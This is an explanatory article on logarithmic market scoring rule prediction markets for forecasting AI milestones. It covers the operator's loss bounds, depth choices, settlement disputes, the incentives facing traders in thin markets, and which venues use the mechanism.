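# Logarithmic scoring rule markets for forecasting AI milestones, and how far thin markets can be trusted

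## How the logarithmic scoring rule market works, and where it is used

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. The usual contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 30 cents is roughly a 30% forecast. Hewlett-Packard has used such markets to forecast printer sales, and the Iowa Electronic Markets have long covered American presidential elections.

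The logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) is a formula for setting prices in a prediction market. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed it in the early 2000s. A computer program called the market maker always offers to buy and sell, and it uses the formula to update its prices after each trade. The market's operator covers the program's losses. The design is attractive for questions few people follow because it guarantees that the operator can never lose more than a known sum and that a trader who moves the price to an honest estimate can expect to make money.

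### Few traders, few offers

The largest prediction markets use an order book. Traders post offers to buy or sell at prices they choose, and a trade takes place when a buyer's offer meets a seller's. Economists call this a continuous double auction. It works well when hundreds of people are watching. In a thin market, one with few traders or little money on the question, someone with news may find nobody to trade with, and then the price won't reflect the news. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) considers the extreme case, in which one person knows something about an event and everybody else knows that they know nothing. Nobody else will bet against that person, so an order book cannot collect what the person knows.

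Better-informed traders also have reason to hold back. In an order book, one trader's gain is another's loss, so an offer to sell at 40 cents is a hint that the contract is worth less. Hanson points out that rational traders who care only about money and have no risks left to insure against should not trade with each other. Many people still do, and he suggests this may be because they are irrational or want to show off their expertise.

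An obvious alternative to a market is a prediction poll, in which participants state probabilities, the organisers score them once the outcome is known, and a formula combines the answers. A poll can produce a forecast with a single participant. With more than one, the difficulty is choosing the formula. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, ran both polls and markets. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project combined the forecasts of its ordinary teams in the last season. It kept the newest fifth of the forecasts, gave the most accurate forecaster about 16 times the weight of the median one, then pushed the average away from 50%. The researchers estimated those settings from three earlier seasons of questions. A new project with a handful of AI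 specialists has no such record to estimate them from.

Combining forecasts also poses a mathematical problem. The method should presumably treat two events as independent if every participant does, and give the same answer whether participants hear a piece of news before or after their forecasts are combined. Hanson cites a result that the only method meeting both requirements is to adopt one participant's forecast and ignore the rest.

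### Paying for an honest probability

A scoring rule is a formula that rewards forecasters based on the probability they stated and what happened. The rule is proper if forecasters get the highest expected payment by stating their true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, from 1950, which adds up the squared errors over all outcomes. The Good Judgment Project used a version that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong). On a yes/no question, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5, and a forecast of 80% on something that happens scores 0.08.

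People also judge forecasters by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 80% likely, about 80% of them happen. Calibration alone is a weak test, since a forecaster can pass it by giving every question the long-run average as its probability, which doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

The logarithmic scoring rule, which the statistician I. J. Good put forward in 1952, pays

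s = a + b · ln(r)

where r is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened, ln is the natural logarithm, and the payer chooses the constants a and b. Set b at $1,000 and choose a so that an answer of 50% pays nothing. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely, and says so, gets $336 if it happens and owes $511 if it does not, for an expected gain of $82. Overstating the belief as 90% turns that into an expected loss of $71. Shading it to 60% cuts the gain to $61. No answer does better than 70%.

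Hanson (2007) notes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that, with three or more outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only proper rule under which the payment depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The penalty grows without limit as r falls towards zero.

### One scoring rule, many forecasters

Hanson let everyone share a single scoring rule. The market always has a current forecast, which anyone may replace at any time. At settlement, when the outcome is officially decided, that person receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. They can't affect the old forecast's score, so they do best by reporting their honest forecast, as they would under a plain scoring rule. Someone who agrees with the current forecast leaves it alone and neither gains nor loses.

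Suppose the forecast opens at 50%, again with b at $1,000. Ana raises it to 60%, Ben raises it to 80%, and the event happens. Ana collects 1,000 × ln(0.6/0.5) = $182 and Ben collects 1,000 × ln(0.8/0.6) = $288. The operator pays out $470, which is 1,000 × ln(0.8/0.5), the same sum one person would have collected for raising the forecast from 50% to 80% in one step. The middle forecast cancels out, so the operator would pay the same total however many forecasts came between the first and the last.

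If the event does not happen, Ana owes $223 and Ben owes $693, and the operator gains $916. Because people can owe money, Hanson has each of them deposit their largest possible loss when they make the change.

### The same rule as a shop selling contracts

Traders on a website do not usually see scores. They see contracts with prices, and the market maker behaves like a shop that never closes. Write q₁, q₂ and so on for the number of contracts on each outcome that traders hold. The program keeps track of one quantity, the cost function:

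C(q) = b · ln( e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … )

with one term for each outcome. A trader whose purchase or sale changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q), and a negative figure means that the trader receives money. The price of a very small amount of outcome i is the rate at which C rises with qᵢ:

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / ( e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … )

The prices always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so we can read them as probabilities. The constant b is the depth parameter. With a larger b, it takes more money to move the price, and the operator can lose more.

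The shop and the shared scoring rule are the same market, and the proof is short. Take the logarithm of the price formula and multiply by b:

b · ln(pᵢ) = qᵢ − C(q)

Suppose each contract pays $1. If outcome i happens, the trader receives $1 for each contract bought on i and has paid the change in C. The profit is therefore the change in qᵢ − C(q), which by the line above equals b · ln(new pᵢ / old pᵢ), the difference between the logarithmic scores of the new and old forecasts. This holds for every outcome and every size of trade, so a trader makes the same profit by changing the forecast as by buying the equivalent contracts. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on market makers for combined bets, gives the same identity from the operator's side, as payout minus revenue.

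Atanasov and colleagues work through one trade using the settings of the Good Judgment Project's LMSR markets, where contracts paid $100 in play money and b was 250. Both prices start at $50, and a trader buys 100 "yes" contracts. The exponent for "yes" rises from 0 to 100/250 = 0.4, and e^0.4 is 1.4918, so the new price is 100 × 1.4918 / (1.4918 + 1) = $59.87. The trade costs 100 × 250 × ln(2.4918/2) = $5,497, an average of about $54.97 a contract. The paper prints $55.02, five cents more than its formula gives. If the answer turns out to be yes, the trader collects $10,000 and makes a profit of $4,503, which matches 25,000 × ln(59.87/50). Each trader in the project started with $10,000, so these markets were fairly deep by the standard that moving one price by about ten points took more than half of a newcomer's money.

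### AI milestone questions

An AI milestone question asks whether an AI system will do a specified thing by a specified date, such as pass a named benchmark (a standard test with published scoring). In the example here, a market on a yes/no question of this kind opens at 50%, b is $1,000 and each contract pays $1. The table shows what it costs one trader to push the price up from the opening.

| New price of "yes" | Contracts bought | Cost | Profit if yes |
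|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 405 | $223 | $182 |
| 75% | 1,099 | $693 | $405 |
| 90% | 2,197 | $1,609 | $588 |
| 99% | 4,595 | $3,912 | $683 |

The trader's profit is the operator's loss, which approaches but never reaches $693 (1,000 × ln 2). An operator can therefore decide how much the forecast is worth and set b so that the maximum loss matches. In the last two rows, moving the price from 90% to 99% takes another $2,303 and adds only $95 to the profit, so even a trader who is nearly sure has little reason to push the price that far.

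Questions like these are difficult for any market, for reasons that have little to do with the formula. One is that few traders are well informed. Anyone who knows how an unreleased model scores on the benchmark probably works for the company that trained it, and most other people are guessing from public results. An LMSR market needs only one informed trader, which is a major advantage here, but an uninformed trader with $223 can trade in it just as easily.

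A contract that pays out in four years also ties up the buyer's money until then. Shabashev (2025), in *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets*, gives the example of a bettor in 2025 who is 80% confident that JD Vance will win the 2028 presidential election while US government bonds yield 4% or more. He calculates that the bettor should pay no more than 64 cents. The correct figure, with the 4% compounded, is about 68 cents, so the price can still be more than ten points below the buyer's estimate of the probability.

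The last difficulty is the settlement criteria, the written rules for deciding which outcome occurred. Hanson (2003) assumes that someone can check the outcome afterwards "with little controversy". That is usually true of elections, but Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain prediction markets, collect cases where it was not, including a dispute over whether the jacket Ukraine's president wore counted as a suit. "Passing a benchmark" can also be unclear, for example if the developer measured the score or the system had outside tools. Some questions about AI are even harder to settle. Klett (2026), in *A New Kind of Prediction Market for Science*, gives the example of whether models are reward-seeking, which no definite event could ever settle.

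### Who uses the rule now

Hardly any large venues use the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Kalshi, which the US commodities regulator approved as an exchange in 2020, runs an order book, and the Iowa markets run a continuous double auction. Polymarket, the large blockchain-based venue, began with an automated market maker and later moved to an order book, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026). Aldridge attributes the change to cost. An operator may be willing to subsidise a market maker while traders are scarce, but once enough of them arrive, they will quote prices to each other without a subsidy. Rahman and colleagues classify nine notable systems and find that three use automated bookmaking, the family that includes LMSR, though one of these, Augur, dropped it in its second version. They point out that for one trader to make a dollar,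 either the operator or another trader has to lose it.

Manifold, a popular site where users create their own questions, uses a different kind of automated market maker. According to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, yes/no questions opened since mid-March 2022 use a rule inspired by Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange. A pool holds "yes" and "no" contracts. In the simplest case, where a market opens at 50%, every trade must leave the product of the two quantities unchanged. A bettor exchanges cash for equal numbers of both contracts, then swaps the unwanted ones into the pool for more of the wanted ones.

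Shabashev argues that consumer sites prefer the constant-product rule because LMSR's single number b sets both the depth and the operator's possible loss, which makes it hard to choose well for thousands of user-made questions, and because pushing an LMSR price close to 0 or 1 takes a lot of money. But reaching an extreme price can take even more money under the constant-product rule. In Shabashev's own example, a pool starts with $100, and traders move it until 10 "yes" and 1,000 "no" contracts remain, a price of 99%. That takes $900 under the constant-product rule, but $566 in an LMSR market whose operator can also lose at most $100. LMSR takes more money near the middle, where going from 50% to 60% takes about $32, compared with $22 under the constant-product rule. With the same subsidy, small trades therefore move the price less in LMSR, while large trades move it less on Manifold.

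Delphi, built by the machine learning infrastructure company Gensyn, is the venue closest to AI forecasting. Gensyn's *Overview of LMSR Market Design for Delphi* (2025) describes a test version with contracts on which model would win a competition. Gensyn chose LMSR because it expected few traders, and its public explainer, *LMSR (Logarithmic Market Scoring Rule)*, called Delphi one of the only live uses of the rule at scale. But the version that Gensyn launched in April 2026 does not use LMSR. Gensyn's *Building Delphi* explains that whoever funds an LMSR market often loses money, which a platform can bear for a small set of chosen questions but not for an open-ended number.

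Pennock (2004) introduced the dynamic pari-mutuel market. As at a racetrack, the winners divide a pool that the bettors have paid into, but the price moves continuously with demand and traders can sell before the end. The operator in Pennock's scheme risks nothing, but buyers cannot know at the time of purchase what a winning contract will pay. Manifold used a system of this type before 2022, and says the benefit of its newer rule is a fixed payout.

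LMSR is now used mostly in small or experimental markets. XO Market, a blockchain venue for niche questions, uses a variant in which depth grows with trading volume. In Blockworks' *Permissionless prediction market XO Market raises $500K in pre-seed round*, its founder called LMSR the best pricing algorithm for prediction markets and complained that "nobody's using it". Companies have used the rule for internal forecasting, and researchers still use it. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), for instance, AI agents start with £1,000 each and take turns trading against an LMSR market maker.

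Most price records from real markets therefore come from venues that use other mechanisms, and they apply only partly to LMSR. Disputes over settlement criteria and traders' reluctance to lock up money for years affect any contract of this kind, so a long record from Kalshi or Polymarket is informative about both. It is much less informative about a market with five traders. An inactive order book shows a wide gap between the best buy and sell offers, or no offers at all, so the inactivity is visible. An inactive LMSR market still quotes an exact price, which may just be the operator's starting price.

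## Theory: what limits the operator's loss

The operator of an LMSR market knows its maximum loss in advance. For a yes/no question that opens at 50% with b at $1,000, the maximum is $693. The proof takes only a few lines of algebra and shows which decisions preserve this limit and which can push the loss to many times that amount.

### Proving the limit

Suppose a market has n outcomes, nobody holds any contracts at the opening, and a winning contract pays $1. By the end, traders hold q₁, q₂, …, qₙ contracts. Each trade costs the change in C, the cost function, and starts from the holdings at which the previous trade stopped. The intermediate values cancel, so the operator has taken in C(q) − C(0) altogether. If outcome i wins, the operator pays out qᵢ, and

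loss = qᵢ − C(q) + C(0).

C(q) is b times the logarithm of a sum that contains the term e^(qᵢ/b). All the other terms are positive, so the sum is larger than that term alone, and C(q) must be larger than qᵢ. The first two parts of the loss therefore come to less than zero, which leaves

loss < C(0) = b · ln(n),

because at the opening each of the n terms equals e⁰ = 1. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, state the limit in this form.

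With b at $1,000, the operator of a market with two outcomes can lose at most the $693 given above. For a market that asks when a system will pass a benchmark and offers eight date ranges, the limit is $2,079. The limit grows slowly with the number of outcomes. *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities* (Dudík, Wang and colleagues, 2021) mentions a market at Carnegie Mellon University that used LMSR to forecast the opening of a new building, with one outcome for each of the 365 days of the year. At b = $1,000, the limit for that market would be $5,900, less than three times the figure for eight ranges.

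The operator's maximum loss keeps growing with the number of ranges, though, so a market that let traders pick ever shorter intervals, down to an hour or a minute, would have no fixed limit. Dudík and colleagues propose running several LMSR markets side by side, from coarse to fine, with less depth in the finer ones. If the depth halves each time the number of ranges doubles, starting from two ranges at b = $1,000, the limits add up to less than $2,773 however narrow the ranges become.

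All this assumes equal opening prices. For other opening prices, the scoring-rule form of the same market is easier to use. In that form, the operator loses b · ln(final price / opening price), where both prices are for the winning outcome. The final price can't exceed 1, so the loss can't exceed b · ln(1 / opening price). With b = $1,000, an operator who opens an outcome at 1% can lose up to $4,605 if it wins. Chen and Pennock (2007), in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers*, give the limit for any scoring rule as the score for being certain and right minus the score of the opening forecast.

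### Any traders, any order, any single verdict

The proof depends only on the final holdings, so the limit on the operator's loss is the same for one trader or ten thousand, for any order of trades, and for one person trading through fifty accounts.

The limit on the operator's loss also holds when the judge rules incorrectly, because C(q) is larger than qᵢ for every outcome i. If traders have pushed "yes" to 99% and the judge wrongly rules "no" after the system passed the benchmark, the operator keeps the $3,912 that the buyers paid and owes them nothing. An operator who is also the judge can therefore have a financial incentive to rule incorrectly.

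Some settlement criteria allow a split verdict, such as paying 50 cents on every contract when the evidence is ambiguous. As long as the payouts across the outcomes add up to $1, the operator's loss is a weighted average of the losses under the single verdicts. Each of those is below b · ln(n), so the average is too. On a question that opened at 50%, the operator never loses money on a 50/50 verdict, and gains $511 if the final price was 90%.

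Abernethy, Chen and Wortman Vaughan (2010), in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, prove a more general theorem for contracts with any bounded payoff. They also prove that if the actual payoff lies outside the range that prices can reach, the operator's loss has no limit, because traders can repeat a trade that costs the operator a constant amount each time. LMSR prices always add up to $1, so the operator's loss has no limit if the payouts add up to anything else.

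### Two winners, refunds and late entrants

Suppose a market on which of three laboratories will be first to pass a benchmark has b set at $1,000, which should limit the operator's loss to $1,099. Traders buy 5,000 contracts on each of two laboratories, for $4,598 in total. Both laboratories then announce a pass on the same day, and the judge declares both first. The operator owes $10,000 and loses about $5,400. The loss could have been larger, because a pair of contracts, one on each of these two laboratories, always costs less than $1 and now pays $2, so each further pair sold would have added more than $1 to the loss.

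A trader who reads the criteria closely and sees that two outcomes could tie can deliberately buy both. The operator can prevent this by writing in advance that tied winners share the dollar, which cuts the loss in the example to $402. Listing "tie" as a fourth outcome also works, but it raises the loss limit to $1,386. The operator can also end up paying two winners by paying on a first verdict, then reversing it and paying the other side without recovering the first payment.

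Cancelling a disputed question and refunding everybody can also push the operator's loss past the limit. Suppose Ana buys "yes" from 50% up to 90% for $1,609, and Ben buys from 90% to 99% for $2,303. Ana then sells all her contracts back for $2,120, a profit of $511. If the operator cancels the market and returns Ben's money, it has only $1,792 in hand and must cover the other $511 itself. If someone buys "no" until the price is back at 50% before the cancellation, Ana and Ben can repeat their trades, and each round adds another $511 to the operator's loss. To stay within the limit, the operator can hold back sellers' profits until settlement, or pay every contract 50 cents, which is the same as a split verdict.

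Unlisted outcomes are a common problem in AI questions, since a laboratory that nobody had heard of when the market opened may win. If all three listed laboratories lose and no contract pays, the operator keeps the money it has collected, provided that traders can sell only contracts they hold. If traders can sell contracts they don't own, a trader can sell one of each for $1 in total, owe nothing, and repeat the trade indefinitely.

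Suppose instead that the operator adds the fourth laboratory in mid-market, at 25%. The other three prices each fall by a quarter, though later traders can push them back up by buying, and the limit rises from $1,099 to $1,386. Adding it at 1% barely changes the other three prices, but if the fourth laboratory wins, the operator could lose up to $4,605, less what traders have already paid in.

Polymarket, which avoids this loss because it uses an order book, handles late entrants by launching such markets with named outcomes, unnamed placeholders that it can assign later, and an explicit "Other". An LMSR operator could do the same. With three named laboratories, two placeholders and "Other", the market would have six outcomes, and the operator's loss limit would be $1,792 from the first day.

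### Changing the depth in mid-market

An operator may start with a small b and want a larger one when a question attracts attention. Suppose the operator changes the depth from b₁ to b₂ at a moment when outcome i has price p, and keeps the price where it is. If i wins, the operator loses b₁ · ln(p / opening price) on the trades before the change and at most b₂ · ln(1/p) on those after it. Added together and rearranged, that is

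new limit = old limit + (b₂ − b₁) · ln(1/p).

Suppose the yes/no question opened at 50%, traders have pushed "yes" down to 5%, and the operator raises b from $1,000 to $5,000. The operator's maximum loss if the answer is "yes" rises from $693 to about $12,700. If the market had opened at 50% with b = $5,000, the limit would have been $3,466. The increase is so large because the operator is now offering many more "yes" contracts at prices starting from 5 cents, while the amount it collected as the price fell was limited by the smaller b.

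Traders who see the change coming can also make a risk-free profit. A trader could buy 2,197 "yes" contracts in the shallow market for $1,609, moving the price from 50% to 90%, then wait for b to rise to $5,000 and sell them into the deeper market for $1,929. The trader gains $319 whatever happens to the benchmark.

Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning*, warn that repeated changes in liquidity could expose the operator to unlimited losses. Their design blends several markets of different depths and shifts the blend as trading goes on. Whenever a shift could lower the cost function, the next trade carries a fee equal to the largest possible drop. The fee removes riskless profits and limits the operator's loss to the largest limit among the blended markets, plus a small amount for blending. It can also make very small trades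 unprofitable, which could matter in a thin market. The researchers have tested the design only in simulations.

Lowering the depth is safe for the operator because the added term in the formula is negative when b₂ is below b₁. If "yes" stands at 90% and the operator cuts b from $1,000 to $200, the operator's maximum loss on a "yes" verdict falls from $693 to $609, and the operator is now certain to gain at least $1,149 on a "no" verdict. The change hurts traders who want to sell early, because they get a worse price in the shallower market.

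Dudík, Frongillo and Wortman Vaughan prove the general result in *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information* (2014). They argue that an operator should often cut the market's depth, because a forecast loses value as the question nears resolution. For example, few decisions made in the last week of 2030 depend on whether a system will pass a test by the end of 2030.

They also consider a trader who learns the result moments before everyone else. If "yes" is at 5% when a laboratory publishes its score, the first person to see it can make up to $2,996 from a market with b at $1,000, even though the operator would have learned the score for free a minute later. Their method, which requires the operator to know the announcement time in advance, changes the cost function just before then so that a trader who knows only the result earns nothing. This suits a competition with a published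 results day but is less useful for model releases, whose dates companies often keep secret.

### What a given depth costs

In LMSR, b sets both the depth and the operator's possible loss, as Shabashev complained. Chen and Pennock show how far another formula can increase depth for the same possible loss. They measure depth at price p by the number of contracts it takes to move the price, which for LMSR on a yes/no question is b / (p(1 − p)) per dollar of price change. With b at $1,000, that is 40 contracts per percentage point at 50% and 211 at 95%.

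The operator loses $1 minus the price on each contract it sells on the winning outcome. If that price is plotted against the number of contracts sold, the total loss is the area between the price curve and the line at $1. A market maker that is deeper at every price has a curve that climbs more slowly, and so a larger area. If two market makers have the same worst-case loss, neither can therefore be deeper than the other at every price. Chen and Pennock compare LMSR with a rule they derive from logarithmic utility, and find that LMSR is deeper near 50% and the other rule is deeper near 0% and 100%.

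They also work out the cheapest way to guarantee a minimum depth. On a yes/no question, the worst-case loss is at least an eighth of that depth. Guaranteeing the 4,000 contracts per dollar that LMSR offers at 50% therefore means risking at least $500, compared with $693 under LMSR. In the $500 design, each contract bought raises the price by the same amount. The market stays just as shallow at high prices, so a trader can move the price from 50% to 100% for $1,500, which no finite sum can do in an LMSR market. An operator worried about someone faking certainty may find LMSR worth the extra $193 of possible loss.

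*An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* extends the trade-off beyond yes/no contracts. In its framework, the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to the depth. *An Axiomatic Characterization of CFMMs and Equivalence to Prediction Markets* (2023) connects such markets to the constant-function rules of cryptocurrency exchanges, a family that includes Manifold's rule, and calls the trade-off simple and direct.

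### Where and when the money goes

The $693 limit doesn't show how the loss spreads over prices and over time, which Moallemi, Robinson and Zhu (2026) study in *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets*. They start from the value of the operator's position when the market price equals the true probability p. For LMSR this is b · H(p), where H(p) = −p · ln(p) − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p) is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer is. b · H(p) is also the operator's expected remaining loss if traders keep the price accurate until the answer is clear.

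| Price of "yes" | Contracts per one-point move at that price | Expected loss still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | $693 |
| 75% | 53 | $562 |
| 90% | 111 | $325 |
| 95% | 211 | $199 |
| 99% | 1,010 | $56 |

The last column gives the operator a reason to choose the opening price carefully. Hanson showed that operators minimise their expected payments by opening at their own beliefs. An operator who thinks a milestone has a 10% chance expects to lose at most $325 after opening at 10%, against $693 after opening at 50%. But opening at 10% raises the worst-case loss from $693 to $2,303, because the milestone may still happen. An operator who cannot exceed a fixed budget might therefore open at 50% and accept a higher average loss.

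The operator loses money faster when prices move more, and the same movement costs more near 0% or 100%. Correcting the price by one point costs the operator about 20 cents at 50% and about $1.05 at 95%. Moallemi and colleagues call a rule uniform if the rate of loss, as a share of the position's value, is the same at every price. Whether a rule is uniform depends on how the price moves. LMSR is uniform if typical price movements at 95% are a little under a quarter as large as those at 50%, and their size follows a particular curve in between. They derive other rules for other patterns of movement.

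The operator can also vary the depth over time to control when the loss occurs. In one example, the price moves like a team's chance of winning a match as the score changes, and the operator wants to lose a quarter of the initial capital on average, at a steady rate. The depth should then be proportional to the square root of the time left, falling to 71% of its starting level halfway through and 32% with a tenth of the time remaining. To lose more of the money early, the operator can cut the depth faster, to 31% by halfway.

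These schedules control the average loss, but some of them require the depth to grow as the deadline approaches, which can greatly raise the worst-case loss, by the formula for a change in b. They also assume that prices move gradually. A benchmark question may sit at 5% for a year and jump to 99% on the day of a model release. The expected total loss is still b · H of the opening price, but the operator then loses much of the money that day. An operator who wants to pay for early forecasts on such a question can more simply start with a generous b and lower it on fixed dates.

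### Years of waiting and many questions

The limit also leaves out interest. An operator who locks up $693 for ten years, when the money could have earned 7% a year, forgoes about $670, nearly as much as the loss the reserve covers. If the operator can invest the reserve at 7%, $352 today grows to $693 in ten years. The platform's rules therefore matter as much as b does, since requiring idle cash roughly doubles the operator's cost of running a long question. Traders also forgo interest on their own payments over the same ten years.

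The limits add up across questions, and the losses do not average out as an insurer's do, because a loss near the limit is the ordinary result of a successful market. If the answer becomes public before the market closes, the price should end at 99% on the correct side, and the operator then loses $683 on a question that opened at 50%. A hundred such questions cost the operator about $68,300, and the operator forgoes another $67,000 over ten years by keeping the reserve for them idle.

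Opening at lower prices reduces the operator's expected loss but adds the risk of a much larger loss if many milestones happen together. If an operator opens a hundred AI milestones at 10% each, and those prices are right, the expected loss is at most about $32,500. But the milestones are not independent, because one strong new model can pass many benchmarks in the same month. If all hundred happened, the operator would owe $230,300 more than traders had paid in.

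Hanson showed that a single LMSR market over every combination of answers has an expected cost no higher than separate markets on the same questions, and a lower one when its opening prices reflect correlations between the answers. Suppose two benchmarks each have a 50% chance of being beaten, and the operator expects that either both will be beaten or neither will. Separate markets have an expected cost of up to $1,386. A single market that opens at 45% for both, 45% for neither and 5% for each of the two mixed results lowers that to $1,018, but it could lose $2,996 if only one benchmark is beaten.

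Prices become hard to compute when one market covers combinations of more than a few questions. A hundred yes/no questions have about 10³⁰ combinations of answers, and Chen, Fortnow and colleagues prove that computing exact LMSR prices over such large sets is intractable in general, even under tight restrictions on the allowed bets.

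## Theory: when honest trading pays, and what few traders change

The operator's loss in an LMSR market is limited whatever the traders know or want, but whether a trader can expect to make money by moving the price to an honest estimate depends on both. The proof that honest trading is profitable relies on some assumptions that are least likely to hold when a market has few traders.

### What an honest trader expects to gain

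Suppose "yes" stands at price p, and a trader believes its true probability is q. If the trader moves the price to r, the profit is b · ln(r/p) if the answer is yes and b · ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it is no. Weighting the two by the trader's own belief gives an expected profit of

b · [ q · ln(r/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) ].

As r increases, this changes at the rate b · (q − r) / (r(1 − r)). The rate is positive while r is below q and negative once r is above it, so the trader does best by stopping exactly at q. Leaving the price alone earns nothing, and every step towards q adds something, so the expected gain is positive whenever q differs from p. Setting r = q gives its size:

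expected gain = b · [ q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ].

The quantity in square brackets is the relative entropy of q from p, a measure from information theory of how far one probability is from another. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) gives the same result for any number of outcomes.

The expected gain is calculated from the trader's own probability, q. If the true probability is t, the average result is b times the relative entropy of t from p, minus b times the relative entropy of t from q. The trader therefore makes money on average only if q is closer to the truth than the old price was, as measured by relative entropy. With b at $1,000, someone who moves a correct price of 50% to 60% expects to gain about $20 but loses about $20 on average.

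The proof also assumes that the trader trades only once, so has no later trade to prepare for. The trader must be risk neutral, meaning that a chance of winning $100 exactly offsets an equal chance of losing $100. The trader must also have enough money to move the price to q, no other interest in the price or the answer, and no influence over the event. Payment must be prompt and correct, since a wait of several years or a wrong verdict can easily cost more than the gain.

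### Twenty dollars for ten points

The table shows the expected gain for an honest trader who is right about the probability, with b at $1,000. The last column shows the cash the trader must put up.

| Correction | Expected gain | Most the trader can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | $5 | $105 |
| 50% to 60% | $20 | $223 |
| 50% to 70% | $82 | $511 |
| 50% to 90% | $368 | $1,609 |
| 10% to 20% | $44 | $118 |
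| 1% to 3% | $13 | $20 |

A trader's expected gain grows roughly with the square of the correction, so small errors are hardly worth fixing. An AI specialist who charges $100 an hour could spend 12 minutes on the correction from 50% to 60% before losing money. Raising an estimate from 1% to 3% would justify eight minutes of work, though that change might matter a great deal if the event is a catastrophe.

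A specialist also has to decide whether to do the research before knowing what it will find. In a market at 50%, a study that is equally likely to leave the specialist's belief at 40% or 60% has an expected trading profit of $20. Even a study certain to reveal the answer would earn only $693, less than the $800 cost of a day's work. For the first study's ten-point correction to pay for that day, b would have to be about $40,000. The operator could then lose $27,700, and the specialist would need almost $9,000 in cash to make the trade.

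With b at $1,000, the people with a reason to trade are mostly those who already know something: researchers who follow the benchmark for their jobs, hobbyists, and staff at the laboratories. The market can collect their existing opinions, but it pays too little to give people a reason to form new ones.

Research also benefits people who did not pay for it. In an example from *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024), one trader buys a clue and trades on it. Another works out the answer from the price change and profits by moving the price the rest of the way, without doing any research. This can improve the forecast, because the market combines the bought clue with what the second trader already knew. Galanis and Mikhalishchev prove that for most kinds of contract, the price always ends up correct once research is cheap enough. They also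 prove that this change is sudden, whereas a poll improves gradually as research gets cheaper.

Yes/no contracts can be an exception. The proof does not cover contracts that pay one amount in at least two possible situations and a higher amount in at least two others, and such contracts can fail even when research is almost free. A yes/no contract has this form whenever several situations lead to each answer, as they usually do with an AI milestone.

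### Traders who come back

Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, stress that honest trading is the best strategy only for someone who trades once. A person who can trade again may do better by misleading the others or by waiting for them to trade first.

Suppose a model will pass a benchmark if and only if its training run succeeded and the organisers accept late entries. Each condition independently has a 50% chance of being met, so the market opens at 25%, with b set to $1,000. Ana knows whether the training run succeeded, and Ben knows whether the organisers accept late entries. Ana can trade first, then Ben, then Ana again.

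If Ana trades honestly at once, she gains $288 by pushing the price to almost zero when the run failed, or an expected $144 by raising it to 50% when the run succeeded. If she waits, Ben moves the price to 50% when the organisers accept entries, and to almost zero when they don't. If he moves it to 50%, Ana then knows the answer for certain and makes $693 by moving the price to almost zero or almost 100%, whichever is correct. That happens half the time, so waiting is worth about $347 to her whether the run succeeded or failed.

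Ana could do better still if Ben believed whatever the price seemed to imply. Knowing that the run failed, she could buy "yes" up to 50%, as if it had succeeded, and be certain to lose $405 on those trades. If the organisers accept entries, Ben would conclude that the model will pass and push the price to, say, 99%. Ana would then sell it back down and collect $4,605. Her average profit from the bluff is about $1,900. Once Ben realises this, he can't assume her trades are honest, so a market in which everyone trades honestly and expects others to do the same will not last.

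Chen and colleagues prove that honest trading is not an equilibrium when traders hold independent pieces of information that jointly influence the answer, because at least one trader could gain by trading differently while the others stayed honest. In *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, Gao, Zhang and Chen (2013) show that when the number of trades is fixed in advance, anyone who can trade after another person's last trade withholds their information until then. They write that the players "race to delay" revealing what they know.

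The incentives reverse when traders hold separate clues to an answer that already exists. Suppose Ana and Ben have each privately tested the same finished model, and each test points to the right answer 70% of the time. If the market opens at 50%, whoever trades first expects to make $82. The other expects only $69, because the price already reflects part of what their test showed, so both want to trade first. When clues are independent given the answer, as in this example, Chen and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium is for traders to trade honestly at their first opportunity.

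Among questions about AI, whether a finished but unreleased model will reach a given score resembles the case of the two tests. Whether any system will reach that score by 2030 is closer to the case in which waiting pays, because the answer depends on funding, chips, research ideas and company decisions, and different people know about each of those. Most real questions mix the two cases, and for these Gao and colleagues found only partial results, including some examples in which honest trading is still an equilibrium.

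As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose shrinking the payment for each later trade by a fixed percentage. They prove that the price then approaches the value justified by all the traders' information, at a speed that depends on the discount. Lowering b on fixed dates has much the same effect, but on a question that runs for years it also reduces the reward for genuine news that arrives late.

*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) gives a more encouraging result that doesn't need a discount. In its model, a few traders take turns revising the price infinitely many times within a fixed period. For a broad class of contracts, called separable, the price converges to the true value in every equilibrium, however much the traders bluff or wait. Ostrovsky argues that if the price settled at the wrong value, some trader would know enough to profit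 from correcting it and would have unlimited chances to do so.

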